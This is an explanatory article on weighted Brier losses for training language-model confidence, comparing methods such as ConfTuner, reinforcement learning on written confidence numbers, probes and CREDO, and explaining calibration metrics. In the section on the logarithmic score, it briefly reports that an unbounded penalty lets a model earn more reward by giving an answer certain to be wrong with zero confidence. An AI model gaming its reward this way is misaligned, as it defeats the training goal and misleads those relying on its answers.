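# Weighted Brier loss for training model confidence, and its effect on calibration and discrimination

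## Confidence, correctness and the Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It comes from meteorology, where it was used to score forecasts such as a 70% chance of rain. More recently, researchers have used it to train language models. The model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is correct, and the training loss is the Brier score of that probability. Several groups have added weights to this loss, but they define the weights differently. The kind of weight determines whether the model still minimizes its expected loss by reporting an honest estimate of its chance of being right.

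The mathematics uses three quantities. The model's confidence, q, is the number between 0 and 1 that the model gives, or that someone reads from it, as the probability that its answer is correct. The correctness label, z, is 1 if a grader judged the answer correct and 0 if not. The true probability of being correct, p, is the chance that the answer is correct given the model's state of knowledge. Among many answers that the model gives in the same state of knowledge, a fraction p are correct. A written answer is either right or wrong, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, but a model with limited information and computation can still be uncertain which.

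A model's confidence matters because a person or program has to decide what to do with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual options: send a hard question to a stronger model, decline to answer, ask a person to review, or spend extra computation only where it is needed. In long texts, the decision can be made claim by claim. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to break its response into single claims and give each a confidence, so that an unverified date in a biography might get 0.3. They then dropped the claims below a threshold before composing the final text. None of these uses work if confidence is high whether or not the answer is correct. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a news article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science (EECS), describes a model that claims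 95% certainty and is right half the time. Such a model is more dangerous than one that is merely wrong, because the user has no signal to seek a second opinion.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. In the standard version, a checker compares the final answer with a known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so a correct answer earns the same whether the model writes "0.5" or "1.0" after it, and whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

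Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. They compare this to a student bluffing on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading.

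They propose stating a penalty for mistakes in the instructions. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and it gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction of t/(1−t) for a mistake. If its chance of being correct is p, answering scores p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) on average, which is positive exactly when p > t. The deduction is 9 points at t = 0.9 and 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2). This rule gives the model a reason to abstain when it is unsure, but its response shows only whether p is above or below t. Learning p itself requires a score that depends on a number the model reports.

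### Verbalised and internal confidence

A model's confidence score can be verbalised or internal. Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes in its output, such as "0.8". It is available from any model, including commercial ones that users can reach only through an interface. Internal confidence is derived from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens (the word fragments from which it builds text) or from its hidden activations (the intermediate numbers it computes).

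A token probability measures how likely the model is to write certain words, which is not quite the chance that they are true. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled many responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. By that measure, base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated on four question sets when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models were no longer well calibrated after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, or when they reasoned step by step before answering. Base models therefore have a good deal of usable information about correctness before any training for confidence.

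The token probability of an answer depends on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested this with five open models and four question sets, holding each answer fixed while changing the preceding text. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The ranking of the answers changed too, and in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this clearly reversed whether verbalised confidence or token probability ranked the answers better. A claim that one is better than the other therefore means little without the prompt under which the token probability was read.

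The two signals also carry partly different information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, just before it committed to an answer. These activations predicted verbalised confidence well beyond what token-based confidence could explain, and also predicted token-based confidence beyond what verbalised confidence could explain. This suggests that each measure captures only part of the model's internal information about confidence. The additional information is not obviously about correctness, since the activations separated correct from incorrect answers only modestly, and no better than token-based confidence did.

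### The Brier score

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his problem was that forecasters could game their grades. A forecaster who knows the scoring system may announce whatever scores well instead of what he thinks will happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would leave no such opening. For a language model's answer it is

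(q − z)²

averaged over all answers, with lower values better. A correct answer costs (1−q)² and an incorrect one costs q². At a confidence of 0.8 that is 0.04 or 0.64. Brier's original version added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The form in use today counts one of them and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports q. The expected loss is

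p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= p(1−p) + (q−p)².

The model's reported confidence q appears only in (q−p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Reporting honestly, with q = p, is therefore the only way to minimize the expected loss. The remaining term, p(1−p), comes from uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. No choice of q reduces it, and it is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5.

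If an answer has probability p = 0.7 of being correct, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25, since the loss treats overstatement and understatement alike, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. The loss penalizes small misreports only slightly, which matters in training. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.0025 to the expected loss per answer, a weak signal when rewards vary between 0 and 1.

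Reporting p gives the best expected score, but this result doesn't help the model work out what p is. Brier gave an example in which it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another should say 0.3 every time, which scores 0.21 in the modern form of the Brier score, compared with 0.22 for saying 0.2 every time. The ten real forecasts he tabulated, which did distinguish wet occasions from dry ones, scored about 0.095. Similarly, a language model that can't tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones does best by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

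### Proper scoring rules and the logarithmic score

A score with this honesty property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. A rule that gives one point when the outcome with the higher forecast probability occurs is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.51 has the same expected score as a report of 0.7 or 1.

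Some plausible scoring rules do not reward reporting the true probability p. If the loss were the plain gap |q − z| instead of its square, its expected value would be p + q(1−2p). This is linear in q, so the best report would be 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. A model trained on the plain gap would learn to report certainty about an answer with a 51% chance of being right, whereas one trained on the squared gap would learn to report 51%.

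The other strictly proper rule in common use is the logarithmic score. Written as a loss, it is −log q for a correct answer and −log(1−q) for an incorrect one. Language models already learn to predict text with a loss of this kind. It differs most from the Brier score at extreme confidences. A wrong answer given at 0.99 has a Brier loss of 0.98 and a logarithmic loss of 4.6 (with natural logarithms). At 0.999 the Brier loss is still just under 1, while the logarithmic loss is 6.9, and at full certainty the logarithmic loss is infinite. Damani and colleagues show that the Brier loss's boundedness matters when the confidence term is combined with a reward for correct answers. If the penalty is unbounded, a model can sometimes get a higher reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

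### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves. In *Weighted Brier Score*, a paper on medical risk models, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) treat calibration and discrimination as the two general aspects of a model's performance and say that calibration gets less attention.

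A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 80% before every dry one is badly calibrated, but anyone who notices the pattern can tell exactly which days will be wet. The constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.21, and the second forecaster's score is worse, at 0.45. Replacing 90% with 100% and 80% with 0% would bring the second forecaster's score to zero, while no relabelling can improve the constant forecast, because it is the same every day. Brier advised forecasters to adjust their scale when their stated probabilities disagree with the observed frequencies.

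A language model's confidence can fail at both calibration and discrimination. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, with a reward for correct answers only. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63.0% right, and its verbalised confidence had a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. (AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.50 means no discrimination.) Writing "1.0" after every answer would give the same scores, because each of the 37% that are wrong would add a squared error of 1 and the rest would add 0. The average probability of the answer's tokens, read from the same model, had an AUROC of 0.72 but a Brier score hardly better, at 0.36. The token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well but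 were far too high.

The model was already overconfident before training with the correct-only reward. Its verbalised confidence had a Brier score of 0.53 on HotpotQA at that point, partly because it got fewer answers right than it did after training. On six other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, training raised the score from 0.41 to 0.46.

The Brier score depends on calibration, discrimination and accuracy, so a single value is easy to misread. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.0475, while one that is right half the time and always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither discriminates between its right and wrong answers. *ConfidenceBench* therefore goes too far in treating lower Brier scores as better calibration, but one of its findings still holds. On its 200 four-option questions, 5 of 15 commercial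 models, all since superseded, scored worse than 0.1875, the score of a random guesser that always gives a confidence of 0.25. Most of those five were reasonably accurate and would have beaten the guesser if their confidence had been even roughly right.

### Where a weight can enter

The phrase "weighted Brier score" has no settled meaning. Zhu and colleagues use it for a weight on decision thresholds, while *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), on agents that use software tools, uses it for a factor of one third on the whole Brier term. A weight can enter in three places:

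- **On the label.** A label weight multiplies the loss by w1 if the answer was correct and by w0 if it was incorrect, so that a correct answer costs w1(1−q)² and an incorrect one w0·q².
- **On the confidence level.** A threshold weight w(c) sets how much errors around each confidence level c count, where the ordinary Brier score counts all levels equally.
- **On the whole Brier term.** A Brier coefficient k sets the size of the penalty against a reward for correct answers, as in z − k(q−z)², which makes misreporting cost k(q−p)² and, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives, favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence.

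## How a Brier loss reaches verbalised and internal confidence

Training changes a language model by gradient descent. The training program works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves them all in the direction that lowers the loss. This needs a chain of smooth steps from the parameters to the loss. The last step, from q to the Brier loss (q−z)², is smooth, with derivative 2(q−z). The step before it isn't smooth when the model writes its confidence as text. To write "0.8", the model picks a token from its vocabulary, and a slight change in the parameters either leaves that choice the same or switches it to a different token.

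Researchers have applied a Brier loss to model confidence in three ways. Some average the loss over every number the model might have written. Others let the model write a number, score it, and make that number more or less likely in future depending on the score. The rest read the confidence from inside the model, where it is already continuous.

### Supervised training on confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, average over the possible numbers. Their prompt asks the model for an answer followed by a confidence, such as a whole percentage. When the model reaches the place for the number, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. ConfTuner keeps only the tokens for the allowed numbers, 0 to N, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Write r_i for the resulting probability of token i, which stands for a confidence of i/N. The tokenized Brier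 score is then

Σ r_i (i/N − z)², summed over i = 0, 1, …, N.

This is the Brier loss of each possible number, averaged with weights r_i, the probabilities that the model writes each number. These probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, so the gradient can be computed exactly.

Li and colleagues prove that a model minimizes the expected score by putting all its probability on the token whose value i/N is nearest to p. Under the ordinary Brier score, writing i/N has an expected loss of p(1−p) + (i/N − p)². The tokenized score averages these losses, weighted by each token's probability, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the token with the smallest loss. If p is 0.667, a model using a scale of 0 to 100 minimizes its expected loss by writing "67" every time. Rounding adds at most 0.000025 to the expected loss on that scale, and at most about 0.003 on a scale of 0 to 9.

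Suppose p is 0.7 and the model writes "50" half the time and "90" the other half. Its average report is 0.7, which matches p. Each of the two numbers has an expected loss of 0.25, so the tokenized score is also 0.25, compared with 0.21 for always writing "70". The extra 0.04 is the variance of the written number. The loss therefore penalizes a model for varying the number it writes, even when the average is correct.

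Training uses only whether a particular answer was correct, because p is unavailable. Suppose an answer is incorrect, and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4. Their losses are 0.81 and 0.25, with a probability-weighted average of 0.586. The gradient for each token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is the token's probability, r_i, times the difference between its loss and the average. The gradient is +0.134 for "90" and −0.134 for "50", so a training step moves probability from "90" to "50". If the answer were correct, the step would move probability from "50" to "90". Because r_i multiplies the gradient, numbers that the model almost never writes get almost no training, which can limit discrimination.

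Li and colleagues tested the method on three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. They trained the models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one response to each, then tested them on HotpotQA and four other question sets. The table gives averages over all five sets. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

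| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Both measures improved for all three models, but Qwen remained far from calibrated. Even on HotpotQA, the set it trained on, its ECE fell only from 0.631 to 0.421, while Llama's fell from 0.480 to 0.041. The theorem describes the model that minimizes the loss, and a few minutes of fine-tuning may not reach that minimum. The choice of training questions also affects calibration. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231.

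The loss scores only the confidence, but its gradient changes parameters that the model also uses to answer. Accuracy averaged over the five sets fell by about two percentage points for Llama and by less than one for the other two. For Llama, Li and colleagues added an ordinary text-prediction loss to keep the model close to its original behavior. This improved Llama's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.072 to 0.041, but the same addition worsened Ministral's from 0.103 to 0.180.

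Calibration and discrimination were both worse when the trained Llama model had to state its confidence before answering. Its average ECE was 0.177 instead of 0.108, and its average AUROC was 0.643 instead of 0.674. The model apparently gets some of its information about correctness from the answer it has just written.

The training also carried over to uncertainty expressed in words instead of percentages. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in its own words, it produced phrases like "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o convert these phrases into percentages. The converted percentages had an AUROC of 0.682, about the same as the percentages the model stated directly, and a somewhat worse ECE of 0.148.

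### Reinforcement learning on a sampled number

In reinforcement learning, the model writes one number, a program scores it, and training makes that number more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Training uses only the score's value, so the score does not have to be differentiable.

The earlier example shows how this relates to the tokenized Brier score. The answer is incorrect, and the model writes "90" with probability 0.6 and "50" with probability 0.4. The reward is the negative Brier loss, so it averages −0.586. If the model writes "90", the reward is −0.81, which is 0.224 below average, and training lowers the logit of "90" by 0.09 times the learning rate. If it writes "50", the reward is −0.25, which is 0.336 above average, and training raises the logit of "50" and lowers that of "90" by 0.20 times the learning rate. Weighted by how often each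 case occurs, the decrease in the logit of "90" averages 0.134 times the learning rate, the same as with the exact gradient of the tokenized score.

The two methods therefore minimize the same quantity, but reinforcement learning adds noise from the choice of number. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train small decision-making models directly on proper scores when the correct labels are known, because this has the same optimum as the reinforcement learning version without its variance.

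Because a number can take several tokens to write, and the model may reason about its uncertainty first, the exact average would have to cover every text the model could have produced. Reinforcement learning needs only the text the model did produce, and its reward can also include other goals. For example, Damani and colleagues add a reward for correct answers.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained only a model's confidence. The model first answers a question, then writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the training program divides by 10 and scores. The program treats the answer as fixed and adjusts only the probabilities of the confidence tokens. It uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the model. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −3, well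 below the normal range of −1 to 1.

This study uses the logarithmic score, with q clipped slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the penalty finite. Like the Brier loss, its expected loss is lowest when q equals p. With p at 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.611. Reporting 0.5 raises it by 0.082 and reporting 0.9 raises it by 0.154, while the Brier loss rises by 0.04 in both cases. The logarithmic score therefore discourages overconfidence more strongly. The results show what a proper score can achieve through sampled numbers, but not that a Brier reward would do equally well.

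The main experiment used Llama-3-8B and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Before training, the model nearly always gave a confidence of 8 or more, with an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.586. Training lowered the ECE to 0.023 and raised the AUROC to 0.859. Accuracy stayed at 63%, as expected when training does not target the answers.

Four other models, with three to nine billion parameters, also improved on both measures, though their calibration gains were less even. ECE after training ranged from 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen2.5-3B nonetheless had the highest AUROC of all, at 0.907. Its confidence scores ranked its answers very well but were poorly calibrated, even though its reward had its optimum at perfect calibration.

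Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects. Training on TriviaQA lowered ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 and raised AUROC from 0.508 to 0.665 on MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. On CommonsenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it raised AUROC from 0.543 to 0.639 but left ECE close to 0.29.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden activations and outputs a confidence. This output is a continuous function of the probe's parameters, so the Brier loss has an exact gradient. The language model is frozen, so its answers and stated confidence stay the same. Training changes only how the probe maps activations to confidence.

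In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used the Brier loss to train linear probes on judges, which are language models that compare two responses and say which is better. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and to provide rewards in training, so they need to know which ones to trust. The researchers had each judge reason about the pair and describe its uncertainty before giving a verdict. They labelled each verdict as right or wrong, then fitted a linear function from the activations at the last token to these labels by minimizing the squared error. They repeated this for different layers and kept the layer whose probe did best on validation data.

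On held-out questions with objectively correct answers, the probes had an ECE between 0.018 and 0.075 across six judges, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for the judges' verbalised confidence. Confidence estimated by asking each judge ten times and counting its votes was also less well calibrated than the probe's, and needed about ten times as much computation.

The probes were better calibrated than verbalised confidence for all six judges on JudgeBench, a difficult set that the probes had not trained on, but worse for all six on the easier RewardBench. For one judge on RewardBench, the probe's ECE was 0.190, against 0.007 for verbalised confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that an overconfident judge looks well calibrated on an easy set, because high confidence is nearly accurate when almost every verdict is correct. The probes had learned to give more cautious estimates, which were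 too low for that set. These results concern only calibration, since neither ECE nor the paper's other main metric measures discrimination.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning method with a supervised probe on five models. The probe had the lower ECE for every model, though the difference was tiny for Llama-3-8B (0.019 against 0.023). Reinforcement learning had the higher AUROC for four of the five, and the two methods nearly tied on Gemma-2-9B. The methods did not always score the same answers, so the comparison is not exact. For Qwen2.5-3B, 25% of the answers were correct in the probe's test and 42% in the reinforcement learning test. The probe also transferred badly to MedQA, where its AUROC was 0.551 and its ECE 0.210, both worse than with reinforcement learning.

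In ConfTuner, Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the frozen Llama model. When they initialized it with the model's own token embeddings, it had an average AUROC of 0.656 and ECE of 0.131, compared with 0.674 and 0.108 when they trained the whole model. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore didn't require changing the model. Li and colleagues attribute the rest to the model learning to keep information about its confidence in its final hidden state, whereas a classifier on a frozen model can use only the information already there.

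### The forecasting study

A probe may have a better ECE than the written number because the activations contain more information about correctness, or only because the written number is on the wrong scale. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) describe a case where these explanations can be distinguished. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, on 302 questions with ten responses each. The question prompt included an explanation of the Brier rule and an instruction to maximize the score.

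The probe was better calibrated than the model's verbalised confidence (ECE 0.044 versus 0.093) but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758). The verbalised confidence was close to accurate below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts stated at about 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude from their overall results that activations hold more information than the model can verbalise. The equal AUROCs on this test don't support that conclusion, but other results in the same paper do. For GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model that the researchers used unchanged, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for verbalised confidence. The probe's advantage remained after they removed responses that gave a probability partway through the reasoning. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash,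 the advantage after a similar check was too small to distinguish from chance.

They also tested relabelling directly, on competition mathematics problems with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated number with a corrected one without ever reversing the order of two answers. This gave the verbalised confidence an ECE of 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143. But the probe was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, a measure based on token probabilities.

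The forecasting probes used the logarithmic loss, so the study doesn't test the Brier loss. It does show that a proper loss doesn't guarantee good calibration. With the same loss and data, probes that combined token activations using learned attention weights discriminated well but were persistently overconfident, while probes that used the covariance of the activations discriminated about as well and were much better calibrated.

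### Differentiable readouts

A probe leaves the model unchanged, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a continuous readout into the model and trains both together, while reinforcement learning improves the answers. The paper argues that training a model through written numbers has two drawbacks that no change to the reward can remove.

The first is the variance of the report. If the model writes numbers with mean m and variance v, the expected squared error against any target t is (m−t)² + v. The v term is the extra 0.04 in the earlier example. The model can avoid it by always writing the same number in the same situation, but in practice models also use the same few numbers across different situations. On mathematics problems, a model trained with the combined reward of Damani and colleagues used only 15 distinct values. Correct and incorrect answers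 often shared a value, so no threshold could separate them.

Fan and colleagues measured how much information is lost when a model writes a single confidence number. They took trained models and replaced the written number with the average of the numbers the model might have written, weighted by its digit probabilities, without changing the model or its answers. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864 for a model trained only on correctness. For the model trained with the combined reward, it rose from 0.831 to 0.852, while ECE hardly changed. Averaging recovered ranking information that was lost in writing a single number, but it did not fix calibration.

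The second drawback is that the loss affects the parameters only through the reward. A sampled number has no useful derivative, so the reward reflects how good the number was but not whether it should be higher or lower. ConfTuner shows that this problem comes from sampling and can be avoided when the written number fits in one token. The program can then add up the losses of all the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and differentiate the sum. The problem remains for longer numbers, because the sum would have to cover every string the model might write.

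Their own method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. An earlier group, Chuang and colleagues, had trained a confidence-token readout with supervised learning. At the end of each response, the program compares the two tokens' probabilities and computes

q = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

The confidence q depends only on the difference between the two logits. A squared-error loss (q−t)², where t is the target, has the exact gradient 2(q−t)·q(1−q) with respect to that difference, so each response gives the model information about the size and direction of its confidence error. The answer itself has no such gradient, and CREDO still trains it by reinforcement learning.

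The model attempts each question eight times, and the target t for each attempt is the average of its correctness label and the share of the eight attempts that were correct. This makes the target less noisy, but the loss, although it has the form of a Brier score, no longer rewards reporting p, the chance that the attempt is correct. Fan and colleagues show that the best readout becomes 0.5625·p + 0.4375·a, where a is the model's overall accuracy on the question. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time and one attempt has an 80% chance of being correct, the best readout for that attempt is 0.625.

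With Qwen3-8B, CREDO had an ECE of 0.103 and an AUROC of 0.933 on mathematics, averaged over three training runs. The combined reward had 0.159 and 0.831. The gap was smaller on programming problems, where CREDO had 0.064 and 0.850 and the combined reward had 0.075 and 0.815. CREDO also gives more influence to attempts whose outcome differs from the model's confidence, so these comparisons reflect several changes at once.

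Further experiments on mathematics, each with one training run, separate some of the changes:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| Two-token readout, trained through the reward | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| Average over digit probabilities, trained directly | 0.251 | 0.671 |
| Separate classifier on a model trained for correctness | 0.106 | 0.902 |

The second row supports the argument for an exact gradient, since only the way of training the readout differs. The third row shows that an exact gradient isn't sufficient. Directly training the average of the digits gave an ECE about as high as training the two-token readout through the reward, and a much lower AUROC. The separate classifier came close to CREDO on mathematics, so most of the benefit there may come from having a dedicated, directly trained output, regardless of how it is attached to the model. CREDO's lead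 in calibration was larger on programming problems, with an ECE of 0.052 against 0.125.

### Gradients, costs and what users see

| Method | Gradient of the confidence loss | What training changes | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenized Brier score | Exact, for numbers of one token | The model | In the text |
| Reinforcement learning on a written number | Sampled | The model | In the text |
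| Linear probe | Exact | The probe only | Outside the text |
| Two-token readout | Exact | The model | Outside the text |

The methods need very different amounts of computation for training. Li and colleagues trained for four minutes on four GPUs (the processors used to train models), while each run of Bani-Harouni and colleagues took seven days on one GPU of the same type. That is roughly 600 times as much processor time, but the studies also used different amounts of data and different models, so the gradient explains only part of the difference. In principle, a probe needs even less training than ConfTuner because the language model isn't updated, but the developer must first collect the model's activations and the labels. CREDO requires a full reinforcement learning run. For a developer already doing such a run to improve the answers, the readout adds little work because the model computes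 the two probabilities anyway.

All four methods take little computation to use once trained. A written confidence takes a few extra tokens, and a probe or readout takes a small calculation on values the model has already produced. Methods that estimate confidence by sampling many answers have to generate all of those answers for each estimate.

Users can read a verbalised confidence in the response itself, whereas a probe needs access to activations and a two-token readout needs access to token probabilities. CREDO's text contains only a marker for high or low confidence, so users see the actual value only if the developer's program displays it. This matters less when another program uses the confidence, and the readout's finer scale is then useful. On mathematics, CREDO's readout offered 372 possible thresholds, compared with 15 for the combined reward.

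When a model is closed, a second model can also supply the confidence for its answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama with the tokenized Brier score to judge GPT-4o's answers. Averaged over five question sets, Llama's confidence had an ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.628 compared with 0.595.

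## Measuring calibration and discrimination separately

Suppose two models each state a confidence in the same ten answers, six of which are correct. Model A says 0.6 every time. Model B says 0.95 for every correct answer and 0.85 for every incorrect one. A has the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.2905, although only B gives correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. A model that switched from B's behavior to A's would lower its training loss but lose all its discrimination. To detect such a change, researchers need to measure calibration and discrimination separately, and most use ECE for calibration and AUROC for discrimination.

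### Expected calibration error and AUROC

To calculate ECE, researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, typically 10 or 15 bins of equal width. If bin b contains n_b answers, with accuracy acc_b and average confidence conf_b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|, summed over the bins.

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.6, so A's ECE is 0. With ten bins, B's answers fall into two. One bin holds six answers, with an accuracy of 1 and an average confidence of 0.95, and the other holds four, with an accuracy of 0 and an average confidence of 0.85. B's ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

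AUROC compares each correct answer with each incorrect one. A pair scores 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two confidences are equal, and 0 otherwise. With n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers,

AUROC = (total score of all pairs) / (n₁ · n₀).

The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. A's confidences are equal in every pair, so its AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. B's are in the right order in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only on the order, so B's would still be 1 if 0.95 were replaced with 0.0002 and 0.85 with 0.0001.

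### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, two of which correspond roughly to calibration and discrimination. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, give a short proof. Group the answers by stated confidence, so that group g has n_g answers, all with confidence q_g, and a share a_g of them are correct. Write ā for the overall accuracy. Then

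Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

reliability = Σ (n_g/N)(q_g − a_g)²,

resolution = Σ (n_g/N)(a_g − ā)²,

uncertainty = ā(1 − ā).

The average loss within a group is (q_g − a_g)² + a_g(1 − a_g), by the same algebra that gave (q − p)² + p(1 − p) for a single answer. Averaging the first part over the groups gives reliability. Averaging the second part gives the variance of the correctness labels within groups. This equals their total variance, ā(1 − ā), which is the uncertainty, minus the variance between groups, which is the resolution.

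Despite its name, reliability is an error, so lower is better. Higher resolution is better.

| Measure | Reporter A | Reporter B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.2905 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.24 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.2905 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

B has the highest resolution possible at 60% accuracy, and its entire Brier score comes from poor calibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, since it then beats always forecasting the average outcome, but B does not meet this standard.

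Unlike AUROC, resolution ignores direction. A reporter who gave confidence 0 to every correct answer and 1 to every incorrect one would also have a resolution of 0.24, but an AUROC of 0.

Real confidence signals can differ in the way A and B do. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals on the same 842 test questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. The table uses ten bins.

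| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on activations | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalised confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. Like reporter A, it stayed near the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten experimental conditions it never went above 0.50. Agreement among samples had twice the ECE, but it was more informative, with twice the resolution and a better Brier score.

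### Bins and sample size

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. With five bins instead of ten, all of B's answers fall in one bin, from 0.8 to 1, so its binned resolution drops from 0.24 to zero. The answers' average confidence is 0.91 and their accuracy is 0.6, so B's ECE drops from 0.37 to 0.31. Merging bins never raises ECE and can lower it, because overconfidence in one part of a wide bin cancels underconfidence in another. In the comparison of three signals, verbalised confidence and the probe had almost the same ECE with 10 bins, but with 15 bins their ECEs were 0.037 and 0.050.

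Expected calibration error (ECE) is more sensitive to the choice of bins when language models use only a few confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that most verbalised confidences take one of two or three values, such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary can move a large share of the answers into a different bin. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, ECE differed by up to about 13% between using 10 bins and using 20.

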